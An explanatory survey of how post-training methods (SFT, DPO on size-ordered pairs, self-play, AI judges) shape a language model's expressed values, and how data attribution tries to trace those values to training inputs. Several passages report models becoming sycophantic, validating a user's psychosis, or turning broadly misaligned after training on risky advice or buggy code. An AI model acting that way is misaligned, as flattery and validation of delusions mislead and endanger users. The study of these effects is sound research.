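# Where a language model's values come from when no human judges its outputs

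## Where values can enter when no one judges the outputs

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and repeats this step to produce a whole response (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Developers build such models in two stages. During pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text. The result, called the base model, can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

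Post-training exists because a base model imitates its sources too broadly. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the people who wrote the pretraining text had many different goals, priorities and levels of skill, and a developer wants the model to imitate only some of these. In their example, a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

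Selecting among a model's behaviours also selects among values. Finished assistants refuse some requests and grant others, differ in how readily they agree with users, and lean one way or another on contested questions such as immigration. Several current methods produce models with such leanings without the step usually credited for them, in which people compare the model's outputs and developers train it towards the ones people like.

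### Demonstrations, preference pairs and reward models

The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts with responses worth imitating, and adjust the model to make those responses more likely. SFT maximises the average of log π(y|x) over the demonstrations, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. Either a person or another model can write the responses. When a model writes them, it is called the teacher, and the model in training is called the student.

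Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgments. The SFT model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one, giving a preference pair of a chosen and a rejected response. Developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). They usually assume, following Bradley and Terry, that a labeller prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when a leads by one point. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

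Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, π_ref the reference model and β a positive constant. Training on this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Nothing in the loss depends on who ordered the pair. DPO needs an ordering, and any ordering will do.

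As post-training recipes have changed, fewer of their steps need a person to compare outputs. In their *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), Lambert and Timbers describe a single sequence in 2022 and 2023 of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes ran from SFT through direct preference optimization (DPO) to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. In 2026, developers train many specialist models and merge them into one.

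### Three grades of judgment-free training

In the strictest grade, there is no judge. This grade includes plain SFT, since nobody scores what the model in training writes. It also includes self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024). SPIN uses the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the negative, the response whose probability training pushes down. Nobody checks whether the demonstration is better.

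A fixed rule can also decide which response in each training pair is preferred. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from an open recipe, Tülu 3, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored candidate responses for about $10,000. They replaced the scoring with a rule based on model size: a model of 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and one of 1.5 billion wrote every rejected response, regardless of content. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of eleven benchmarks. The rule reflects a human belief that larger models answer better on average, but no one applies that belief to a particular response, and sometimes the smaller model's answer is better.

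In the third grade, an AI judge replaces the human labeller. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of responses using about ten written principles, then used its judgments to train for harmlessness. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. This falls outside the strict case because someone chose the principles and a model applied them to each output.

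Working pipelines mix the grades. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers published all the training data. The reasoning version learned first from pairs of responses ordered only by the size of the model that wrote them (32 billion parameters against 0.6 billion), then from reinforcement learning that combined programs that checked answers with a model acting as judge. For the chat version, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data included 125,000 size-ordered pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. The finished chat model is therefore not an example of judgment-free training, but an experiment that trains only on the size-ordered pairs can be.

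### Expressed values and how to measure them

An expressed value is a consistent tendency in how a model answers questions that call for a normative judgment. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) contrast "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which is value-laden, with a question about the current immigration rate, which only asks for a fact. The definition makes no claim about inner commitments. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) also count only traits that show in generated text. They argue that surveys built for people rely on respondents having agency and coherent preferences, which they do not attribute to models.

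One measure is the distribution of stances on contested topics. Bhatia and colleagues chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then assigns every answer probabilities of supporting, being neutral on or opposing the topic, and the average over answers and questions is the model's value on that topic:

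v(T) = average over x and y of p(s|x,y,T), for s = support, neutral, oppose.

A result of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on immigration would mean that the model mostly takes the supportive side. GPT-4o classifies the outputs but has no part in the training. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

The other measure ranks values against one another, using 43,960 queries from an earlier stress test by Zhang and colleagues. Each query sets two values in competition, for example legal justice and the sharing of experience. Sun, Conmy and Engels applied this measure to Olmo 3 in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. The longer write-up, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes the procedure. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 6 on both values, and the higher-scoring value wins the match. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns all the matches into one strength score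 for each of 265 values. RLHF uses the same formula for responses.

Ranking a model's values this way assumes that its priorities are transitive and do not change with context. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, tested how well this assumption holds by fitting rankings on 90 percent of the matches and predicting the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1 percent for xAI's Grok-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a single ranking summarizes some models' priorities poorly. Refusals also distort the rankings. For certain values, the top-scoring answer is usually a refusal, so a model that refuses often will appear to prioritize all of those values. Sun and colleagues built a second version of the test without refusals to avoid this problem.

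### The general solution and the place of each input

RLHF and DPO share one objective: the highest average reward, minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. The solution is

π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The sign ∝ means that dividing by a constant for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a one-line proof. For any model π, the objective equals a fixed number minus β times the KL divergence from π to π∗, so it is highest when π equals π∗.

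Under this formula, the odds between two responses after training are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose 80 percent of the reference model's answers oppose a policy and 20 percent support it. If the reward is higher by β for supporting answers, the odds of support rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, and the share of supporting answers rises from 20 to about 40 percent. If the reward is the same for both, the reference model's 80 to 20 split remains. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

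The reference policy π_ref reflects the base model and every earlier stage of training, and the constant β sets how much reward it takes to move away from π_ref. Demonstrations, negatives and judges all act through the reward r, even when no reward model exists. This is possible because the formula can be rearranged to express r(x,y) as β log[π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses to it. DPO fits this implicit reward to the preference pairs.

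The implicit reward r can be derived for size-ordered pairs. Let p_large(y) and p_small(y) be the two models' probabilities of writing response y. Given responses a and b, one from each model, the odds that a came from the larger model are p_large(a)/p_small(a) divided by p_large(b)/p_small(b). The DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward between a and b equals the logarithm of those odds. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, r is therefore the logarithm of p_large/p_small. Self-play gives a reward of the same form, with other distributions replacing p_large and p_small, which agrees with a theorem of Chen and colleagues.

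| Method | What plays the part of r | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Reward model's score | Human labellers |
| AI judge | Score fitted to the judge's verdicts | Judge model and written principles |
| DPO on size-ordered pairs | log(p_large/p_small) | The two models that write the pairs |
| Self-play | log(p_demo/π_ref) | Demonstrations and the model's own answers |
| SFT | β log(p_demo/π_ref) | Demonstrations |

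Substituting the expression in the last row into the general formula cancels the reference model and leaves π∗ = p_demo, the distribution of the demonstrations. Korbak and colleagues likewise describe SFT as matching the training data. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result. They derive SFT as a special case of learning an implicit reward and find that the term tying the model to its reference has no effect on the updates. Their derivation depends on one particular choice of distance between distributions, so it is more an interpretation of SFT than a discovery about it. Still, it implies that under SFT the starting model matters only as the point where training begins, and that enough training on enough demonstrations should remove its influence.

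*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers trained copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions, with answers that matched the majority view of either Democrats or Republicans in controlled proportions. The eleven resulting models ranged from almost no agreement with Democrats to almost complete agreement. A second round of SFT brought all of them to parity when each party supplied between 40 and 60 percent of the new answers. A round of DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. Because the researchers labelled these pairs by party, the training was not free of human judgment, but the experiment shows how each method responds to a signal of known content. The balanced signal had the effect the formula predicts.

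Training prompts affect values differently, because the objective is an average over them and its exact solution places no constraint on any other prompt. The model's responses to other prompts, which include most value-laden questions a user might ask, depend on how the network generalises. In the same study, opinions on questions outside the training data moved in the direction of the mixture, though less far, and levelled off once one party supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers. The sampling rule determines which responses get into the training data, and when a model trains on its own answers, the temperature changes their relative probabilities.

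This describes an ideal case. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent π∗ and that real training stops early.

### Why the values must have a source

There is a short argument that a language model's values have particular sources even when no human judges its outputs.

1. The trained model is a function of its inputs and the random seed.
2. Inputs that do not separate two value profiles cannot select between them.
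3. The trained model has one profile and lacks others that training could have produced.
4. So something among the inputs, or the seed, separates those profiles, and whatever does so carries the values.

Premise 1 is close to a fact about software, because the same inputs and seed give the same weights, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. It is useful only if the list of inputs is complete, and that list has to include the training method. Liu and colleagues compared five sequences of training methods on the same mixtures of opinions. They found that the choice of sequence had more effect than the choice of model or demographic group on how much a model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. Models exaggerated it least when the sequence ended in reinforcement learning.

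The general formula gives an exact instance of premise 2, since the odds between supporting and opposing answers do not change when r is equal for both. The premise holds for the inputs taken jointly, but not for each one taken alone. For example, the demonstrations might be written in a newspaper's house style, with no political content, and the base model might associate that style with the paper's editorial line. Neither the demonstrations nor the base model would produce the editorial line alone, but together they might. The source of a value is therefore sometimes a combination of inputs.

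Premise 3 can fail too. A model whose stance changes with the wording of the question has no consistent value profile to explain. If retraining the model with a new random seed produces a different profile, the profile is due to chance.

"Carries" in the conclusion means only "makes the difference". An input can carry a value without mentioning it and without anyone intending it to.

### Values as side effects

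One objection is that values need no separate source because a model can acquire them while learning something else. There is good evidence that this happens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with its user, more than doubled in Olmo 3 during DPO. The rate was higher after training on the size-ordered pairs alone, in which nobody had marked any response as good or bad, than after training on the GPT-judged pairs.

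In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism by splitting r into a sum of terms, one for each concept that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. A concept gets a term even if it is merely more common among the chosen responses. In Olmo 3's preference data, they found such signals that led to sycophantic answers and weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Arora and colleagues saw a related effect when they used DPO to induce fifteen values separately. Inducing one value raised others, and each of the fifteen made the models more validating and sycophantic. Their pairs came from labelled datasets, so the study shows only how training spreads a value once a signal favours it.

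The learned tendency can even exceed anything in the training data. Geng and colleagues took a model that wrote about 6 bold section headings per response and trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. The model then wrote 81 per response. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the count to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. The count rose only when the preferred response had more headings than the other, so the difference within the pairs caused the increase.

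The heading result also answers the objection, because a side effect is still an effect of some input. The objection does refute the stronger claim that a value in the model implies an opinion in the data or a decision by a developer. Anyone searching for sources therefore has to look at what the responses advocate, how they differ, and what the base model associates with those differences.

### Judgments already in the text

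People who raise the other objection accept the argument but dispute the label. They say human judgments were there all along, because pretraining text is full of people praising, condemning and advising. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that values may enter during pretraining but set this aside to study post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) goes further and argues that descriptions of AI in the text can themselves make a model better or worse aligned.

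Values can also enter through demonstrations. The dialogues in Chen and colleagues' dataset came from OpenAI's Turbo models, although Chen and colleagues call the responses human, and any preferences that OpenAI had trained into those models could pass to the model trained on the dialogues. Olmo 3's developers took responses to chat and safety prompts from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They also decided which prompts to include, and they removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. When choosing among finished candidates, they asked each one a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. That last step is a human judgment of outputs, but picking one of eight candidates conveys only three bits of information, compared with many thousands from a labelled dataset.

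This objection is right, and it limits what "no human judgments" can mean. Bai and colleagues wrote of general AI systems that "we cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if these stay hidden or implicit. "No human judgments" can accurately describe one stage of training, in which neither a person nor a model standing in for one compared or scored responses to produce the training signal. It cannot describe a model's whole history, and the absence of judgments at one stage does not make the outcome neutral. Chen and colleagues carefully present self-play as a way to do without "additional human or AI feedback".

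## What it takes to attribute a learned value to a source

Attributing a value to an input means making a counterfactual claim: the value would differ if the input had been different. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, express such claims about whole stages of training as potential outcomes, a notation from causal statistics. Let Y(1) be the model's behaviour after training that includes the stage, and Y(0) its behaviour if the updates of that stage had never happened. The effect of the stage is then

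τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Developers who have trained one model have observed only Y(1). To learn Y(0), they have to train a second model or estimate how it would behave.

Anyone who attributes a value to a source also has to specify the comparison outcome, Y(0). "The teacher made this model cautious" could mean that the model is more cautious than one with no teacher or than one with a different teacher, and one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

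### Removing an input and swapping it

Suppose a student model trained on one teacher's demonstrations refuses 30 percent of borderline requests. The base model, which has seen no demonstrations, refuses 2 percent, and a student of a second teacher refuses 29 percent. The refusal rate is 28 points lower without demonstrations, so the student needs them to refuse. It hardly matters which of the two teachers wrote them, because switching teachers lowers the rate by only 1 point. A researcher who compared only the two students might conclude that the refusals do not come from the demonstrations, when the rates are close because both teachers demonstrate refusal about equally often.

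Removing an input often changes other things too. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared the Olmo 3 base model with a version they had fine-tuned on a small sample of its demonstrations. The base model gave a usable, assistant-like answer 14.5 percent of the time, against 49 percent for the fine-tuned version. A base model may therefore rarely validate a user's feelings only because it rarely answers the user. When the researchers started the base model's reasoning with the word "Okay", the gap between the two models closed entirely for some behaviours. Swapping one input for another avoids this problem because both students are assistants, and researchers have swapped teachers and prompts with Gemini and Olmo models. Some inputs can be swapped but not removed, because every model starts from some set of weights and sampling a response requires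 a temperature or a rule that replaces it.

Deleting part of a dataset can also accidentally amount to a swap, because the remaining data makes up a larger share of the total. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Deleting some of the web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50 to 57.1 percent, and the model then solved 15 more of 200 test problems than after a random deletion of the same size. The deleted web text may have hurt performance, or the model may have benefited from the larger share of arithmetic.

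In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues write out three such questions. Let f(θ) be a measurement on a model with trained weights θ.

- Removing example z: f(θ without z) − f(θ).
- Reweighting z: the rate at which f changes as the weight on z rises slightly above 1.
- Replacing the data mixture w with w′: f(θ trained on w′) − f(θ trained on w).

Most attribution methods estimate the effect of reweighting training data, while developers usually want to know how a model's values would change if they used another teacher or dropped a dataset. An estimate of the effect of reweighting does not justify a conclusion about either of those changes.

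### When two inputs act together

Removing an input, even perfectly, can give misleading results if it interacts with another input. Suppose a developer finds an unwanted trait, such as flattery, in 45 percent of a student's answers and suspects both the teacher and the prompts. The developer trains three more students, removing the suspect teacher, the suspect prompts or both by replacing them with ordinary ones. The table shows two patterns the results might follow.

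| | Complementary inputs | Redundant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trait rate with neither suspect input | 5% | 5% |
| With the suspect teacher only | 10% | 40% |
| With the suspect prompts only | 10% | 40% |
| With both | 45% | 45% |
| Cost of removing either one from the full recipe | 35 points | 5 points |
| Gain from adding either one to the ordinary recipe | 5 points | 35 points |
| Shapley value of each | 20 points | 20 points |

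The complementary pattern would arise if the teacher flattered people only when they asked about their own work, and only the suspect prompts contained such questions. Removing either input would then reduce the effect by 35 points. These reductions add up to 70 points, but the whole effect is only 40, so reporting that "the teacher accounts for 35 points and the prompts for 35" would count most of the effect twice.

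In the redundant pattern, each input is enough on its own. Removing either one lowers the rate by 5 points, so a developer who removed them one at a time would probably conclude that neither was responsible, even though together they raise the rate by 40 points.

The interaction is the rate with both inputs, minus the rates with each input alone, plus the rate with neither. It is +30 points for the complementary pattern and −30 for the redundant one, but its size depends on the scale. Under the general solution, independent influences multiply the odds of a response instead of adding percentages. Starting from 5 percent, two inputs that each raise the rate to 20 percent would together raise it to about 54 percent, compared with 35 percent if percentages simply added. A surplus over simple addition is therefore weak evidence that the inputs' effects depend on each other. The patterns in the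 table still show an interaction under this stricter test, since multiplying odds would predict 19 percent for the complementary pattern and 89 percent for the redundant one.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a popular way to divide credit. It averages what an input adds over every possible order of introducing the inputs. In the complementary pattern, the teacher adds 5 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, an average of 20. In the redundant pattern, it adds 35 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, again averaging 20. The prompts also get 20 in each pattern, so the shares add up to the full 40 points both times. This division is fair, but it hides the difference that matters most to a developer, which is that replacing one input nearly eliminates the trait in the complementary pattern but barely reduces it in the redundant one.

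Reporting all four rates avoids the problem, but the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with two versions each require 32 runs, and more if the developer repeats each run with several random seeds. Applying the same method to individual demonstrations is infeasible, since there may be hundreds of thousands of them.

### Scoring individual training examples

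Data attribution replaces those retraining runs with an estimate. Each method scores every training example by how much it contributed to some behaviour, using quantities that researchers can compute from the existing model. The central quantity is the gradient, a list of how fast a loss changes as each of the model's weights increases. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the current example's loss.

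Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions, a classic method from robust statistics, into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Computing an influence function takes three steps.

1. Choose a number φ that measures the behaviour, for example the log-probability of one particular answer.
2. Work out how the trained weights would shift if training example z counted for slightly more. The shift is proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H, the Hessian, is a matrix describing how sharply the training loss curves. The inverse of H makes the shift large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it is steep.
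3. Multiply by the gradient of φ to see how the behaviour changes:

score(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

If the score is positive, giving the training example z more weight should strengthen the behaviour, and removing z should weaken it. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score likewise means that removing the example is expected to make the model less confident in its prediction. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which seldom holds for large networks. The Hessian H is also far too big to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers often approximate it with EK-FAC.

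Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the whole training run instead of analysing its endpoint. In the ideal version of their method, TracIn, one measures the loss on a test response z′ before and after every update and credits the drop to the training example used in that update. All the credits then sum exactly to the total fall in loss on z′. Doing this would require choosing z′ before training starts, so they approximate the drop. For a small step of size η, it is about η times the dot product of the gradients for z and z′. Adding this up over saved checkpoints with weights w₁, …, w_k gives

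TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′),

where ℓ is the loss and ηᵢ the step size around checkpoint i.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the training example and (1, −1) for the test response. The dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so with a step size of 0.1, training on the example lowers the loss on the test response by about 0.1. A negative product means the step makes the test response less likely. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score rollouts the same way during reinforcement learning and discard those with negative scores. Their training uses a reward model, but the dot product can be computed without one.

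Both methods start from a particular output, which makes them awkward to use for values. No single answer captures sycophancy, and the highest-scoring training examples may share only wording with the answer being studied. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) therefore use φ to measure a concept. They find a direction v in the model's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. They set φ = v · a(x), where a(x) is the activation on input x, and compute each training example's influence on φ.

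In one comparison, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon and commenting on identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence linked it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the half of the training set known to be misaligned.

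Simplifying the formula makes the scores much faster to compute. Without the curvature and the way weights connect the two inputs, the formula reduces to the dot product of v with a gradient at a single layer. Projection difference replaces that gradient with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response. The "vector filter" also drops the model's own response, leaving v · a(x, y). Kowal and colleagues took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

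*Concept Influence* tested the scores by supervised fine-tuning on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the trait each time, and the Concept Influence method did best overall. Training only on top-ranked examples raised it. According to the paper's summary, a model trained on the full insecure-code dataset scored about 1 percent for "evil", and one trained on the selected subset scored about 10 percent. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training data, such as faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, looked nothing like the behaviour it caused.

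A concept can also have several parts. The target in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) is a simple linear formula that predicts refusals from 75 internal features of a small Llama model. Habibi et al. measured how one training step on each of 200 demonstrations would change the formula's coefficients, and found that a demonstration's main effect often fell on features it was not meant to change. Retraining without such demonstrations improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the formula is a rough guide. It classified 69.6 percent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, compared with 68 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

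### How well the scores match retraining

In 2026, several groups checked attribution scores computed along the training run against actual retraining. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left one example out of one update, replayed the rest of the run and recorded the change in loss on held-out data. They repeated this for many examples, ranked the examples by measured effect and compared that ranking with the estimated one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

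They traced much of the error to the formula existing methods use, which assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers instead train with AdamW, an optimizer that averages past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Accounting for AdamW improved the scores in every setting.

| Training run | Learning rate | Scores assuming plain gradient descent | Scores accounting for AdamW |
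|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The Llama runs are closest to the training that gives assistants their values, but their results are weaker. At the higher learning rate, even the corrected ranking is only loosely related to the true one. Deng and colleagues explain that the approximation at each step gets worse with larger steps, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run.

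In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained correlations of 0.845 and 0.833 on GPT-2 with two such methods. However, their training runs were very short, with only 16 updates (512 sequences in batches of 32).

The scores can become unreliable over a realistic number of updates. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC, a method that differentiates exactly through every update, to a run of 30,518 steps. The numbers overflowed, and 44.7 percent of the scores were not finite. After the researchers limited the size of the intermediate values, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another, neither distinguishable from chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

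Lee and colleagues' results also bear on whether to attribute a value to a single block of text or to a whole family of data. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09), but patterns for whole families carried over. They then deleted one family at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without code traces, it solved 139. A statement such as "this demonstration made the model cautious" may therefore hold for only one training run, while a statement about a teacher or a source of prompts is more likely to hold in general.

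All of these tests measured changes in loss or arithmetic ability, so a method that passes them might still fail to predict which side a model takes on immigration. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and found only moderate functional agreement, even among methods of the same type. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) used synthetic training data with a full record of its origin and found that a ranking can have a plausible link to a source, an effect under retraining or a stable score without having the other two.

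### What a ranking of examples can miss

Sorting examples by score always puts one of them at the top, whether or not it explains anything. *Where do LLM values come from* illustrates this with an Olmo 3 model that began to validate a user's psychosis after DPO, which included some AI-judged pairs. In the same dataset, the highest-scoring pair favoured complying over refusing and the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusing. The ranking doesn't explain why one kind of pair prevailed. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with their arithmetic data, where worked examples were two to three times as common among the most harmful blocks as in the data overall, and about equally over-represented among the most helpful.

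Scores for small removals also miss causes spread over the whole dataset. Pruthi and colleagues noted that if a training set contains near copies of an example, deleting one copy probably changes nothing, even though the copies together matter. This is the redundant pattern again, with documents in place of the teacher and the prompts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects the scores. They taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to fifty, the share of the right documents that a method called TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. For EK-FAC, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

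Part of this failure can be fixed. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for a fact is concentrated in a few tokens, and that standard methods dilute it by averaging over the whole document. Changing the loss and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Values may be harder to attribute, because a cautious or even-handed tone may not be concentrated in a few tokens.

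Rosser and Lee ran the most direct test on values. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 base model on about 25,000 demonstrations and studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of a question, validating feelings and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the demonstrations by several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. Except for refusals, this mostly reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of demonstrations at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the demonstrations contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model use such phrases less. Stripping the bold formatting from every demonstration did not make the model use bold less often either.

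The attribution methods could find a concentrated cause. In a control experiment, researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. The trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model rated most responsible lowered the rate to zero, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 13.9 percent. Removing those selected by EK-FAC, the most compute-intensive method, lowered it only to 12.2 percent.

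A further experiment suggests why the ordinary behaviours were so hard to remove. Training on coding problems alone produced the liberal lean and the both-sides framing. If a small, unrelated part of the data is enough to produce a behaviour, no modest deletion can eliminate it. Rosser and Lee suggest that either every demonstration pushes slightly in the same direction, or the base model already contains an assistant character that almost any demonstrations bring out, but their experiments do not show which. Coding problems did not produce refusals, however. Deleting the top-ranked demonstrations reduced refusals, and adding such demonstrations to the coding problems brought them back. Refusal is therefore the only one of the seven behaviours with a well-supported source in the fine-tuning data.

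Deleting documents can fail to remove a behaviour even when its cause is concentrated, because the cause may lie in units smaller than a document. Matlin and colleagues describe an example from a study by Coalson and others of toxic language in a small model. Dropping the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent, but scoring tokens instead and penalising about 2 percent of them during training reduced it four- to tenfold.

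Methods that judge an example by its content can detect only what is visible in the text. The language model that did well in Rosser and Lee's control experiment was looking for bad financial advice, which is easier to recognise than buggy code. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that training on buggy code lowered some of an Olmo model's safety-related values. Text embeddings, which represent a passage's meaning as a list of numbers, did not predict this shift because the prompts were ordinary coding requests. The model's own activations predicted it moderately well. Detection by content is hardest when a teacher model passes on a trait through data that never mentions it, because reading the data cannot reveal the trait.

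### Predicting a value before training

Data attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed, which makes it easy to accept whichever examples seem to fit. *Where do LLM values come from* proposes a stricter test, in which one uses only the starting model and the dataset to predict which values will rise and which will fall, then trains the model and compares. Unlike a ranking made afterwards, which always yields some candidate source, such a prediction can be wrong. It must also account for the net effect of examples that push values in opposite directions. The paper's attempts at such predictions, based on differences in activations, did better than chance but were inconclusive.

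The example of the teacher and the prompts shows how demanding this can be. In the complementary pattern, a developer who had tested each input separately would know that the rate is 5 percent with neither input and 10 percent with either one alone. The developer would then predict 15 percent for the combination by adding the two effects, or 19 percent by multiplying the odds. To predict the true 45 percent, the developer would have to know that this teacher flatters people in response to these particular prompts.

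An easier version allows some training first. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona, such as a sycophantic one, on topics like those in their training data and on other topics. When the two rates were plotted against each other, after a transformation that stretches out values near 0 and 100 percent, they often fell on a straight line. A developer could use such a line to estimate how often a trait will appear on other topics based on how often it appears on familiar ones, but would still need a trained model to measure the familiar rate.

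A correct prediction does not prove that its author has identified the cause. Matlin and colleagues treat forecasting an outcome and changing the data as separate kinds of evidence, and add that even a successful change does not show that the reasoning behind it was right. In the Olmo work, refusals distort the value rankings, so someone who predicted only the change in refusals would also have ranked many safety-related values correctly. To test whether one of those values has its own source, a researcher would have to change the demonstrations for that value, leave the refusals unchanged, and retrain.

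## Self-play training from demonstrations alone

Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) in January 2024. It needs only a set of demonstrations and a starting model. Later papers found it unstable and proposed replacements, but it is still the best place to begin because its mathematics separates what the demonstrations, the starting model and the prompts each contribute.

### One iteration

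Let π_t be the model after t iterations and p_data the distribution that the demonstrations come from. Each iteration has three steps.

1. For every prompt x in the demonstration set, sample one answer y′ from π_t.
2. Train a new model π, starting from π_t, to minimise the average of

   log(1 + exp(−λ log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] + λ log[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)])),

   where y is the demonstration and λ a positive constant.
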